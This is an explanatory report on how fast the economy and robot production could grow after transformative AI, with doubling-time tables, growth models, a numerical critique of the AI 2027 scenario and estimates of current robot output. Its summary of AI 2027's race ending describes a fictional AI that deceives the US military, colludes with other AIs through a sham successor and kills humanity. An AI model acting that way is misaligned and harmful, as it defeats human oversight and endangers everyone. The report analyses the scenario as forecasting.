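# Economic growth after transformative AI: robot production, doubling times and automated economic zones

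## Growth rates, doubling times and why automation could change them

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Economists and AI forecasters disagree widely about how fast output would grow once machines could do most or all of the work people do now. Some expect growth of about 4% a year, a little faster than today, while others expect the economy to double every year or even faster. They disagree partly about facts, such as how long a factory takes to build, and partly about how machines and people combine in production, which is easier to follow with a little growth theory.

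Gross world product (GWP) is the value of all final goods and services the world produces in a year; gross domestic product (GDP) is the same measure for one country. Explosive growth is GWP growth above 30% a year, the threshold in Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. That definition covers only thinking, so a forecast of fast physical growth must also assume capable robots. A special economic zone (SEZ) is an area with its own, usually lighter, business rules, and some scenarios put the first AI-run industry in one.

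### Doubling times

An economy that grows at a yearly rate g is (1 + g)^t times its starting size after t years. Setting this factor equal to 2 and solving for t gives a doubling time of ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years.

| Growth a year | Doubling time | Size after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 28 years | 1.28 |
| 4% | 17.7 years | 1.48 |
| 15% | 5.0 years | 4.0 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 |
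| 85% | 1.13 years | 470 |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 |
| 300% | 6 months | about 1 million |

Dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate approximates the doubling time well in the top two rows but fails lower down. At 100% growth, it gives 0.7 years instead of one year. Small differences in doubling time also compound. An economy growing at 100% a year doubles only about six weeks sooner than one growing at 85%, but if they start at the same size, it is more than twice as large after a decade.

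The right-hand column is for comparing rates, and the bottom rows are not ten-year forecasts. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the consequences of very rapid AI progress, human energy production equals roughly 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. If energy use rose in step with output, an economy growing 300% a year would need all of that sunlight after less than seven years, and one growing 100% a year would need it after a little over thirteen.

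### How fast the economy has doubled so far

For most of history, world output took so long to double that nobody would have noticed it growing. The standard figures come from the economic historian Angus Maddison, who in *The World Economy* puts growth of world output at 0.3% a year from 1500 to 1820, 1.6% from 1820 to 1950 and 3.9% from 1950 to 1998. For earlier centuries, the website for the OECD's *The World Economy* gives multiples from the same work. From 1000 to 1820, population rose fourfold and income per person rose by half. In the thousand years before that, population rose by a sixth and income per person did not rise. These multiples convert into the following doubling times.

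| Period | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 to 1000 | 0.015% | about 4,500 years |
| 1000 to 1820 | 0.22% | about 320 years |
| 1820 to 1950 | 1.6% | 44 years |
| 1950 to 1998 | 3.9% | 18 years |
| 2025 | 3.5% | 20 years |

The figure for 2025 comes from the World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026) and, like Maddison's, adjusts for differences in living costs between countries, which gives more weight to fast-growing poorer economies. At market exchange rates, the World Bank puts growth at 2.9% for 2025 and forecasts 2.5% for 2026, which implies a doubling time of 28 years. The International Monetary Fund forecasts 3.1% for 2026, as ABC News reported in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The current doubling time is therefore between 20 and 28 years, depending on the year and how countries are weighted.

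In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) fitted a few exponential curves to estimates of world output since two million BC. Output doubled every 860 or 909 years in the farming era, depending on how Hanson joined the curves, and about every 15 years in the industrial era. Hanson calculated that another jump of similar size would reduce the doubling time to one to two weeks. This extrapolation from three past eras is a reason not to treat the present growth rate as fixed, but it includes no mechanism and gives little information about AI in particular.

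The historical figures are also uncertain. Hanson took most of them from the economic historian Brad DeLong, and Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014) reprints DeLong's account of the method. For the years before 1820, DeLong had population estimates but no output data, so he inferred incomes from the slowness of population growth. In his words, he had to "make data up out of thin air". He also multiplied the growth in output per person since 1800 by a further factor of four, to allow for goods that did not exist then. Spread evenly over two centuries, that adds about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly the difference between the growth rates implied by Hanson's 15-year doubling time and Maddison's 18-year one. Growth still accelerates under any of these choices.

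Some countries have grown much faster than the world as a whole. In *Learning from Double-Digit Growth Experiences*, Werker (2012) found 33 stretches between 1960 and 2010 in which a country's growth averaged at least 10% for eight years or more. No country had more than one. At 10% a year, an economy doubles in 7.3 years. The longest stretch was China's, from 1977 to 2010, which is long enough for an economy growing 10% a year to become 23 times as large. Many of the others are less impressive than they look, because natural resource exports drove or enabled 17 of the 33 and nine were at least partly recoveries from war. South Korea, often considered a model of fast development, is not on the list. A Hoover Institution count found 11 economies with growth above 7% for 25 years or more.

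There are very few examples of annual growth above 30%. Guyana's output rose 62.4% in 2022, according to Rosales and Suarez (2023) in *The world's fastest growing economy*. But Guyana is a small country that began producing oil in December 2019, and as Werker points out, GDP rises almost mechanically by the market value of whatever oil a country extracts. Guyana's growth is therefore not evidence that a broad industrial economy can grow that fast.

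### Why more machines are not enough

Growth theory starts from a production function, Y = F(K, L), where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, vehicles) and L is labour. If a country doubles both its capital and its labour, output should double, because it can build a copy of every factory and staff it. If it doubles only the machines, output rises by less, since the same workers must run twice as much equipment.

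A simple example shows how growth stalls. A country's output is K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where K is capital and L is labor, a common textbook form in which capital earns a third of all income. The country starts with one unit of each, so output is also one. It invests a quarter of its output in new machines, and 5% of its machines wear out each year. Capital grows by 20% in the first year. But with the same number of workers, eight times as many machines yield only twice the output, while eight times as many wear out. Capital stops growing at 11.2 units, when the 0.56 units invested each year only replace the machines that wear out. Output per person then stays at 2.24 times its starting level.

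Real economies have avoided this because technology keeps making each worker more productive, by about 2% a year in the developed world since the Industrial Revolution, according to Trammell and Korinek's review of economic models, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023). The stock of machines grows roughly in step with that improvement.

The harm from a shortage of workers depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. It is the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of machines to workers when wages rise 1% relative to the cost of machines. If every car at a taxi company needs a driver, buying a second car for each driver adds no rides, however cheap cars become, and the elasticity is zero. If sensors and software can do the driving, the company can replace drivers with equipment at a fixed rate, every extra car adds rides,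 and the elasticity is infinite.

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is one or below, growth from adding machines alone gradually stops, as in the worked case above, where it is exactly one. If it is above one, capital can drive growth by itself if the machines are productive enough. Trammell and Korinek put the elasticity in today's economy at one or below. They reserve the term "transformative AI" for AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth by itself, which is a narrower test than the comparison with the Industrial Revolution.

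### When machines do the labour

The extreme case is perfect substitution, where output is Y = AK + BL. Here A is what a unit of capital produces in a year with nobody attending it, and B is what a worker produces. As machines multiply, the workers' part becomes a rounding error and output is simply proportional to capital. If the economy reinvests a share s of its output and a fraction d of its capital wears out each year, then

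growth rate = s × A − d.

With the numbers from the worked case (a quarter reinvested, 5% wear, and A equal to one), growth is again 20% in the first year. This time it stays at 20% every year, so the economy doubles every 3.8 years without any new technology.

Trammell and Korinek read A as the number of machines a machine can build in a year, so an engineer could try to estimate it. The reinvestment share matters just as much, and it is partly a political choice. If machines produce 1.4 times their own value each year, an economy that reinvests a quarter of its output grows 30% a year, while one that reinvests three quarters grows 100%, doubling every year. Forecasters who agree about the robots could therefore still predict very different growth rates.

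If research keeps improving the machines, A rises and growth speeds up. In Trammell and Korinek's illustration, the robots double in number in year one and triple in year two. The usual objection is that land and minerals do not multiply. In Trammell and Korinek's version with a fixed natural input, machines face diminishing returns again, and growth continues only if there is technical progress. Automation still has a large effect, because steady growth in that model equals the rate of technical progress divided by one minus capital's share of income. With progress of 1% a year, growth is 1.5% when capital earns a third of income, and 20% when capital earns 95% and natural resources the remaining 5%. Resources earn less than 5% today. If they turned out to be hard to replace, their share would rise as machines multiplied, and they would limit growth much sooner.

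### A factory that copies itself

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this with a toy example. Suppose an automated factory can build another automated factory in two years, and owners use 75% of the factories to build copies and the rest to make other goods. After two years, 100 factories have built 75 more. The stock grows 1.75-fold every two years, so the doubling time is 2 × ln 2 / ln 1.75, or about 2.5 years. This is equivalent to growth of 32% a year, just above the threshold for explosive growth.

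The example ignores wear, and its doubling time is quite sensitive to the share of factories that make copies. It is 3.4 years if half of them do and 6.2 years if a quarter do. The two-year copying time has some basis, since the paper gives one to three years as the lead time for new power plants and high-tech factories, excluding permits, and notes that Tesla built its Shanghai plant in ten months. But building an assembly plant does not copy the mines, chip plants, machine-tool makers and other industries it depends on, and the example assumes that automated factories can supply all of that for each other.

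The same paper gets a shorter doubling time from a robot's earnings. A robot that works nearly around the clock might replace five times the hours of a $50,000-a-year employee, and so earn $250,000 a year. After $25,000 a year for electricity, computing and repairs, a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in less than six months. If owners reinvested everything, the stock of robots could double in that time. This estimate deserves less weight than the factory example because it values the robot's work at today's wages, which would not last once robots were plentiful (the paper does say the high returns hold only until the market saturates). It also ignores that owners can't buy robots faster than factories can build them.

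Fast growth in one sector also takes time to raise the growth rate of the whole economy. Suppose self-copying factories start at 1% of the economy and grow 32% a year, while everything else grows 2.5%. Total growth is 2.8% in the first year, 5.9% ten years later and 21% after twenty years. The factories do not become larger than the rest of the economy until year eighteen.

### Robots, robot output and GDP

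A forecast of "doubling" can therefore refer to the robot stock, which is the number of robots in working order, or to yearly robot output, which is the number factories build in a year. If the world has a million robots, built 100,000 last year and builds 200,000 this year, yearly output has doubled but the stock has grown by at most 20%. If yearly output keeps doubling, the stock will soon double every year too. The stock will also keep growing for years if output levels off, even though output growth is then zero. The two growth rates match only once the economy has settled into the steady growth described by the equation above.

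GDP is a less direct measure of physical growth. Real GDP weights each product by its share of spending, so a sector's physical output can grow enormously while its weight shrinks because its prices are falling. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of American farming, which became vastly more productive over the twentieth century and now accounts for less than 1% of US GDP. The paper therefore forecasts physical expansion, meaning manufactured goods, buildings and infrastructure, rather than GDP. Standard statistics also tend to miss much of the value of new kinds of goods. And GDP can rise without any new robots if software takes over more office work.

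## AI 2027: a million robots a month in special economic zones

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which factories copy themselves. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own AI research during 2027, and superintelligence follows within months. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues despite evidence that its AI has goals of its own, while in the alternative "slowdown" ending, it spends a few months rebuilding the AI so that people can follow its reasoning. Most of the scenario concerns software, spying and politics. The industrial part takes up only a few pages and some footnotes, but it includes specific numbers that readers can check for consistency.

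### How the zones start

In the race ending of AI Futures Project's AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain's AI, Agent-5, is far beyond the best humans in every field by mid-2028. It persuades the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while Chinese AIs make the same argument about the US in Beijing. To arm faster, both countries open networks of special economic zones, where an AI plans all production and the government waives the usual red tape.

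People build the first factories. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars, and workers who have lost their jobs to AI move to the zones for very high pay. Agent-5 gives them detailed construction instructions through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, because its designs are generations ahead of anything they know. The first stage therefore requires superhuman planning but not capable robots.

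The zones make some consumer goods and weapons, but most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity. By the end of 2028 they produce a million new robots a month. The zone economy would double in about a year if it were truly autonomous, but it doubles faster because it can trade with the human economy.

AI 2027 doesn't specify how large a majority goes into new capacity. Suppose it is 60%, and 5% of machines wear out each year. Under the growth equation from the previous section, the machines must then produce 1.75 times their own value annually for capacity to double in a year.

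"Robot" also has a broad meaning here. In the slowdown ending it covers humanoids, autonomous vehicles and specialised assembly-line equipment. Kokotajlo and Lifland add in *Footnotes*, the notes to the scenario, that many of the new robots cannot move and are closer to machine tools. A million a month is therefore not directly comparable with current humanoid output, which Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, puts at perhaps 10,000 a year.

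### What trade adds

According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, trade helps a new zone by letting it buy what it can't yet make and cannibalise equipment that the human economy already has. They expect this effect to be huge at first and then fade, because a larger robot economy makes more of its own supplies and needs more than people could sell it.

AI 2027 gives no figure for the faster doubling time, but another of its notes allows a rough estimate. In the scenario, economic growth accelerates by about 1.5 orders of magnitude over a few years, and the note defines one order of magnitude as a cut in the doubling time from twenty years to two. Dividing twenty years by 10^1.5, or 31.6, gives 0.63 years, which is between seven and eight months. An economy with that doubling time triples every year. The intended doubling time could also be one year, since that would be an acceleration of 1.3 orders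 of magnitude, which may have been rounded up to 1.5.

### Where the one-year figure comes from

AI Futures Project offers four reference points for the doubling time, each much faster than the one before:

- The human economy doubles about every twenty years, and the fastest-growing countries have sometimes doubled in less than ten.
- A modern car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year.
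- Plants and insects can double in weeks.
- Bacteria double in hours, so a robot economy might one day resemble a new kind of algae that doubles twice a day and covers the oceans in two months.

The car factory is the only one of the four that suggests a figure near one year, so the estimate depends mostly on it. Kokotajlo and Lifland call their arithmetic a napkin calculation. The Empire State Building has 2.77 million square feet of floor and weighs 365,000 tons. Tesla's Shanghai plant has 4.5 million square feet, so at the same weight per square foot it would weigh about 590,000 tons. It probably weighs less, since a low building needs lighter supports than a skyscraper. The plant makes 750,000 cars a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons. On these numbers, it produces its own weight in cars in under five months.

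The calculation is reasonable, but like the two-year copying time in the previous section, it leaves out the industries that supply the plant. If the mines, power stations and supplier plants behind one car factory weighed ten times as much as the factory, the same arithmetic would give more than four years. Cars are also much easier to make, ton for ton, than most factory machinery. AI 2027's one-year figure is a guess at the net effect of these corrections and better technology, and the paper does not present it as a derivation.

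The biological examples are weaker evidence for 2028. They show that physics allows matter to organise copies of itself in weeks or hours, but not when engineers, even superhuman ones, could build an industrial economy that does so. AI Futures Project concedes that this is hard to predict, and compares it to asking the inventors of the steam engine how long a modern car factory would take to make its own weight in cars.

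### Converting car factories

In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, AI Futures Project bases its estimate of early robot production on existing car factories. The United States builds roughly one million cars a month, so someone who bought 10% of the car plants and converted them might get 100,000 robots a month. OpenBrain, by then worth $10 trillion, starts buying and converting plants in February 2028, and forecasts in the story put output at a million robots a month by the middle of the year.

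The first step assumes one robot per car, which is conservative because a humanoid robot weighs much less than a car. A million 100-kilogram humanoids weigh as much as 50,000 cars, or 5% of monthly US car production. If the typical robot were an autonomous truck or a large machine tool, making a million a month could use as much material as the entire US car industry.

The second step, from 100,000 to a million in four or five months, is harder to justify. AI 2027 acknowledges in a note that this is faster than any past conversion of assembly lines. It uses the American car plants that switched to aircraft and tanks in the Second World War as a precedent, and assumes that superintelligent management would make the switch about five times faster.

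Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, expands on the wartime comparison in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. The US government asked Ford to build a bomber factory at Willow Run, and three years later it was finishing a bomber every hour. Ford had almost unlimited money and government support, talented managers, and long experience of building and staffing factories. Alexander argues that superintelligent AI would have all of these. Investors would offer the money, and governments afraid of falling behind China would remove obstacles. Buying the plants would be easy, since OpenAI was already worth more in 2025 than all American carmakers except Tesla combined.

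Willow Run is good evidence that a determined government can get a complicated product into mass production in a few years, but it is less useful for predicting growth after that. In *Once robots can do physical jobs*, an online discussion of Todd's estimates from January 2025, Kokotajlo found that wartime aircraft output rose about tenfold in the first year or two, then slowed to roughly doubling each year. This would be expected if most of the early gain came from moving existing factories and workers to a new product, which a country can do only once, so later growth has to come from building new plants.

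Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, was far more bullish in that discussion than the scenario is. He guessed that superintelligence could get annual production to a million humanoids within six months and a billion within about a year. The scenario has 12 million robots a year at a similar point, about 80 times fewer.

### The zones from 2029 to 2035

In 2029 the two countries end their arms race and agree to replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor. The agreement is a sham because the successor serves the AIs, not the people. By late 2029 the zones are overcrowded with robots and factories, and governments open new ones around the world. A few people still work in niche industries that sell to the robot economy, for example by collecting unused equipment and selling it for scrap. Everyone else pretends to work or lives comfortably on a basic income.

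In AI 2027, the robot economy has filled the old and new special economic zones and large parts of the ocean by early 2030. For about three months, it expands across prairies and icecaps, covering them with factories and solar panels, until the AI decides that people are in the way and kills them with biological weapons. By 2035, the AI's machines have launched trillions of tons of planetary material into orbit around the sun.

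### Running the numbers forward

The table projects robot output from the end of 2028 for two doubling times, the stated one year and the 7.6 months implied by the 1.5 orders of magnitude. It assumes that no robots wear out and that output rose steadily from zero over the second half of 2028, which gives a starting stock of three million.

| End of | Output a month (1 year) | Stock (1 year) | Output a month (7.6 months) | Stock (7.6 months) |
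|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2028 | 1 million | 3 million | 1 million | 3 million |
| December 2029 | 2 million | 20 million | 3 million | 25 million |
| June 2030 | 2.8 million | 35 million | 5.2 million | 49 million |
| December 2034 | 64 million | 1.1 billion | 720 million | 7.8 billion |

These numbers are large, but too small for the events AI 2027 describes in 2029 and 2030. If each robot does the work of five people, as in the earlier example of a robot that works nearly around the clock, the robots at the end of 2029 would replace 100 to 125 million of the world's more than three billion workers. Most of those robots would be busy inside the zones. AI could have made office work and management obsolete by then, but most of the world's farming, building, nursing and cleaning would still need people. That is hard to reconcile with the scenario's description of a population that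 only pretends to work.

The ocean is a bigger problem, even if "large parts" means just a tenth of it, or 36 million square kilometres, covered by the end of March 2030. An economy that doubles every 7.6 months grows about fourfold in the fifteen months before that date. If its area grew at the same rate, it would already have covered nine million square kilometres at the end of 2028, roughly the land area of the United States. Zones that covered only 10,000 square kilometres at that point, about the size of Lebanon, would have to double every five and a half weeks. Thinly spread solar panels could make the area grow faster than output, which would narrow the gap but probably not close it.

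The scenario's robot economy must speed up from doubling in months to doubling in weeks at some point in 2029. That is the pace of plants and insects, which AI 2027 says robots might "eventually" match. It is also an acceleration of well over two orders of magnitude, more than the 1.5 in the scenario's own note. The figures for 2028 are consistent with each other, but the takeover of the planet in 2030 relies on a second jump in technology that the scenario never dates or quantifies.

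### The slowdown ending

Industry grows no more slowly in the slowdown ending than in the race ending. The delay affects AI research in late 2027, and AI Futures Project repeats its discussion of robot doubling times almost word for word. Robot production starts sooner in the slowdown ending. The zones open early in 2028 and are running by May, and the projected date for a million robots a month is about half a year earlier than in the race ending. AI 2027 doesn't explain the difference, which may just be a result of writing the endings separately.

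In July 2028 the United States and China agree to a treaty and the arms build-up eases, but the number of robots and factories keeps growing exponentially. Robots become commonplace in 2029, and basic income and foreign aid end poverty even in developing countries. Inequality still soars, because people with the right AI investments pull far ahead and scarce goods such as Manhattan penthouses become even less affordable. Governments grow dependent on taxing AI companies, much as some poor countries depend on oil. Around 2030 rockets begin carrying people to settle the solar system.

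AI 2027 gives no growth rate for these years beyond calling GDP growth "stratospheric". The only figures are in Alexander's essay, which compares GDP growth of 25% a year under half-hearted automation with 50% under full automation. He uses the comparison to explain why a government would feel pressure to cooperate, and it is more an illustration than a forecast. At 50% a year, GDP would double every 1.7 years, more slowly than the zones do. Both rates are possible at once as long as the zones are a modest part of the economy.

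### What rests on superintelligent management

AI 2027 calculates how quickly a car factory produces its own weight in cars and how many robots a tenth of America's car plants might build. Nearly everything else in its robot forecast is judgement, and most of the judgements depend on the assumption that superintelligent AI can run physical industry far better than people can.

The scenario relies on that assumption at every stage. AI designs robots that are better and cheaper than today's, tells each worker which piece to install where, and tracks every supplier's deliveries. Kokotajlo and Lifland do not think the robot economy would run out of raw materials, because by the time it outgrew human mines, millions of superintelligent AIs would have found new deposits and invented ways to exploit them, such as robots that strip-mine the seabed.

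The fivefold speed-up is the closest AI 2027 comes to measuring the effect. It is supported partly by a remark from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest datacentres in about a tenth of the normal time. AI 2027 takes this "with a massive grain of salt" and says it would otherwise project much faster growth. In the 2025 discussion, Kokotajlo also supported the figure by arguing that SpaceX seems to move about five times as fast as its rival Blue Origin, so physical bottlenecks can't be all that strict.

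Both comparisons show that management matters, but they select unusually fast projects and show how quickly a firm can finish one project when the rest of the economy supplies it at normal speed. An industrial explosion would require mines, power stations and chip plants to speed up together. If superintelligent management also accounts for a factor of five in the doubling time, an autonomous zone under ordinary management would double every five years, or grow 15% a year. AI 2027 applies the factor only to converting factories, so this calculation only roughly indicates how much the growth rate depends on management.

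### Objections

Alexander admits he is "skeptical" that the conversion could take one year when the wartime conversion took three, but he adds that his co-authors have done their homework and that he can object only on "vague heuristics".

Participants in *Once robots can do physical jobs* raised more specific objections. They were discussing Todd's estimates a few months before *AI 2027* came out, so their objections apply to the method and not to the scenario's exact numbers. Several pointed out that a humanoid has many more motors and joints per kilogram than a car and so needs more machine time. Todd accepted that this might double the difficulty. Another participant doubted that so many car factories could convert so fast, because he remembered Musk having trouble getting manufacturers to make Tesla's doors an unusual shape. Kokotajlo responded to doubts about complexity by arguing that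 cars and robots share most of their basic components, including batteries, chips, motors and sensors, and that the first robots could be slow and clumsy as long as their software was clever.

Todd mentioned an estimate that making a billion robots a year would need ten times the world's current lithium production. At the same ratio, the scenario's 12 million a year would need 12% of current production, which is a lot for a new industry to obtain in one year but probably not impossible. Robots would need the equivalent of all current production once output reached 100 million a year, in late 2030 or early 2032 depending on the doubling time. Lithium is therefore less of an objection to 2028 than to the scenario's later years, when AI 2027 assumes there will be new mines and perhaps new chemistry.

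Repairs may be a more serious difficulty. A participant who had often flown to Monterrey, a Mexican manufacturing city, described planes full of technicians flying in to service automated equipment. He estimated that a car driven twenty hours a day for three years would need 22 times the usual maintenance, which would cost about twice the price of the car. Todd conceded that he might have underestimated hardware costs by a factor of two. If robots cost twice as much to build and keep running, each would produce half as much relative to its cost, and an economy growing 100% a year would slow to about 50%. Growth would still be explosive, but the economy would take 1.7 years to double instead of one.

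The journalist Timothy B. Lee has a more sweeping objection, though he was not discussing *AI 2027* in particular. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, debate when AI could sustain and expand itself without people. They disagree mainly about hardware. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from the first robot with all the abilities of a human body to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable ones at work. His example is a company whose sidewalk delivery robots already worked well six years earlier and seemed about to be everywhere, but still aren't. He also thinks that factories depend on knowledge nobody has written down, such as the right settings for one particular machine in a Taiwanese chip plant.

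Cotra replies that robots lack good brains more than good bodies, and that firms will train AI on this undocumented knowledge because automating the work is profitable. A sufficiently capable AI could also relearn it by trial and error. Lee's delivery robots are weaker evidence against a scenario with superintelligence, because he suspects that thin margins and engineering work held them back, and the zones have unlimited money and very good engineers. His point about repair and reliability is a stronger objection, because learning how a joint wears over a year of use takes about a year, although accelerated testing would help.

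The two agree that an AI could run a society by directing people who wear cameras and earpieces, which supports the scenario's first stage because Agent-5 builds its zones in a very similar way. But Lee thinks this would be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost, and that it would take tens of millions of people. In the race ending, that interval lasts little more than a year. Even Cotra, who thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years and possible much sooner, allows a good deal more time than that.

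### Revised dates

Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a note added later that 2027 was their single most likely year for AI that matches top experts, though they never regarded it as certain, and their median dates ranged from 2028 to 2035. They moved their forecasts earlier in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027, and they put the chance of AI able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%.

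These forecasts are about software and assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. If they are right, superintelligent managers could arrive roughly when they do in the scenario, but a better forecast of coding ability is not evidence that a factory can copy itself in a year. In the group's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, governments cap the number of robots.

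## How many robots are made today, and how fast output could rise

AI 2027 gets to a million robots a month by assuming that superintelligent AI manages the factories. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimate how quickly production could grow if ordinary human engineers, managers and workers ran everything. They assume that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work, so that demand is almost unlimited. Their estimate leaves out any help from the new robots in building more robots.

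In their report, Denain and Rivière first look at how fast robot output is growing and how fast output of other complicated goods grew in past emergencies. They then check the results against the supply of parts and the time it takes to build factories.

### Output in 2025

| Type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 300% |
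| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months | 130% |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years | 9% |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 29% |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years | 22% |

Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners. Quadrupeds are four-legged robots used mostly for inspection, security and surveillance. Chinese makers sell them for over 90% less than the American firm Boston Dynamics, and the cheapest cost about $1,600. Robotic arms are the oldest category. Car and electronics factories buy most of them.

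Official statistics roughly confirm the figure for arms. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before, and had five million in operation. The federation forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, growth of only 7% a year. Growth is faster in China, where output of industrial robots in October was 26% higher than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *China's high-tech manufacturing powers October industrial growth* (2026).

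### Why the humanoid trend is weak evidence

If humanoid output kept doubling every six months, factories would make about 75 million in 2031 and 75 billion in 2036, or about nine for every person alive. The trend has to slow at some point, but three years of data are too few to predict when.

Fast growth is also easier from a tiny base. Doubling humanoid output from 16,000 takes another 16,000 robots, which one or two firms can supply. The Chinese company AgiBot shipped about 9,700 in the first half of 2026, according to the market research firm Counterpoint Research (2026). Doubling the output of robotic arms takes another 570,000 machines, along with new factories, suppliers and customers.

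Counterpoint attributes more than 60% of shipments in that half-year to entertainment, performance, research and the collection of training data. Manufacturing took 13% and logistics 5%, or about 4,000 robots between them. Labs and event organisers need a limited number of humanoids, so growth in their purchases is a poor guide to demand if the robots were good workers.

Denain and Rivière consider the ten-month doubling time for quadrupeds more reliable, but they still give the humanoid trend some weight. Humanoid makers have hardly begun to invest in automated production lines, because demand has never been high enough to require them, and those investments could keep growth high for a while.

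The number of humanoid robots made in 2025 is uncertain. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* agrees with Denain and Rivière, while Fortune (2026) reports a count of just over 13,000 from the research firm Omdia. The International Federation of Robotics counted only about 7,000, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026), but its count excludes consumer and military models. The gap between 7,000 and 16,000 is more than one doubling, or about seven months of growth on the current trend.

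Counts for the first half of 2026 differ just as much. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists estimates of 19,100 and 22,000 worldwide, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese firms alone shipped over 30,000. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) gives the most recent figures, from Counterpoint, of more than 16,000 in the third quarter and 38,000 in the first nine months. It attributes most of the growth to shops, theme parks and public venues. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the total for 2026 will be about 54,000. That is 3.4 times Counterpoint's figure for 2025, a doubling time of nearly seven months, so growth has slowed only slightly, if at all.

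### What happened in past emergencies

Denain and Rivière estimate the effect of a sudden jump in demand by comparing the factors by which yearly output grew before and after six historical shocks. The last column divides one factor by the other.

| Product | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
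| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière use a range of 1.4 to 2.2 for the most comparable cases. Multiplying today's growth by these factors gives doubling times of 5 to 8 months for quadrupeds and 10 to 16 months for arms, drones and wheeled robots. For arms alone, the same calculation gives about 10 to 20 months because their output is growing so slowly now.

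The range leaves out the rubber industry, which started from almost nothing and took four years to reach scale. It also leaves out drones, which are the product most like a robot and accelerated least. The drone figure is worldwide, and production probably rose more steeply in Ukraine, where it went from small workshops to more than two million drones a year. It is unclear whether output that already grows very fast would accelerate by the same factor as output that grows slowly. American tanks are the only case in the table that began with output more than doubling each year.

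Robot output could grow faster than wartime output did, because robots that could replace much of the world's manual labour would be worth far more than any product in the table, and firms would have stronger reasons to solve every shortage quickly. It could also grow more slowly, because wartime governments could order whole industries to change what they made. In *Once robots can do physical jobs*, Kokotajlo guessed that a wartime-scale effort, without superintelligence, might multiply humanoid output tenfold every year, from 10,000 robots a year to a billion in five years. Nothing in the table grew nearly that fast. At synthetic rubber's growth rate, output would rise from 10,000 robots a year to 22 million in five years.

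### Factories and parts

With unlimited money, a Chinese firm could probably build a robot factory in six to nine months. In most Western countries a new plant takes at least two years, though firms can convert an existing car plant in six to ten months. Ford took eight to ten months to switch a plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles. These conversion times make AI 2027's rapid conversion of car factories look less extreme than it does when compared with the three years at Willow Run. However, switching from one kind of car to another is easier than switching from cars to robots.

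Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, 40,000 construction workers, and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run the plants. The world economy could supply all of this without difficulty. However, the estimate is based on one small US factory, Agility's RoboFab, and assumes that RoboFab will reach 60% of its target of 10,000 robots a year. It now makes 150 to 500 a year. If other factories did no better, they would need 12 to 40 times as much floor space to make 10 million.

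Parts are a tighter limit, and the scarcest are high-precision reducers. A reducer is a set of gears that trades a motor's speed for turning force, so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers. In Denain and Rivière's parts list, each humanoid needs six of the planetary type, which suits joints that bear a lot of weight. The world makes about three million of these a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if they all went to humanoids. It also makes two million cycloidal reducers a year, and each humanoid needs four, which gives the same limit.

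Torque sensors and the encoders that track a joint's position would run out next, at 1.25 million humanoids a year, followed by servo motors at about 4.5 million. Making a million humanoids a month would take 24 times the present supply of reducers, ten times the supply of torque sensors and nearly three times the supply of servo motors. Cameras, bearings, wiring and batteries are plentiful.

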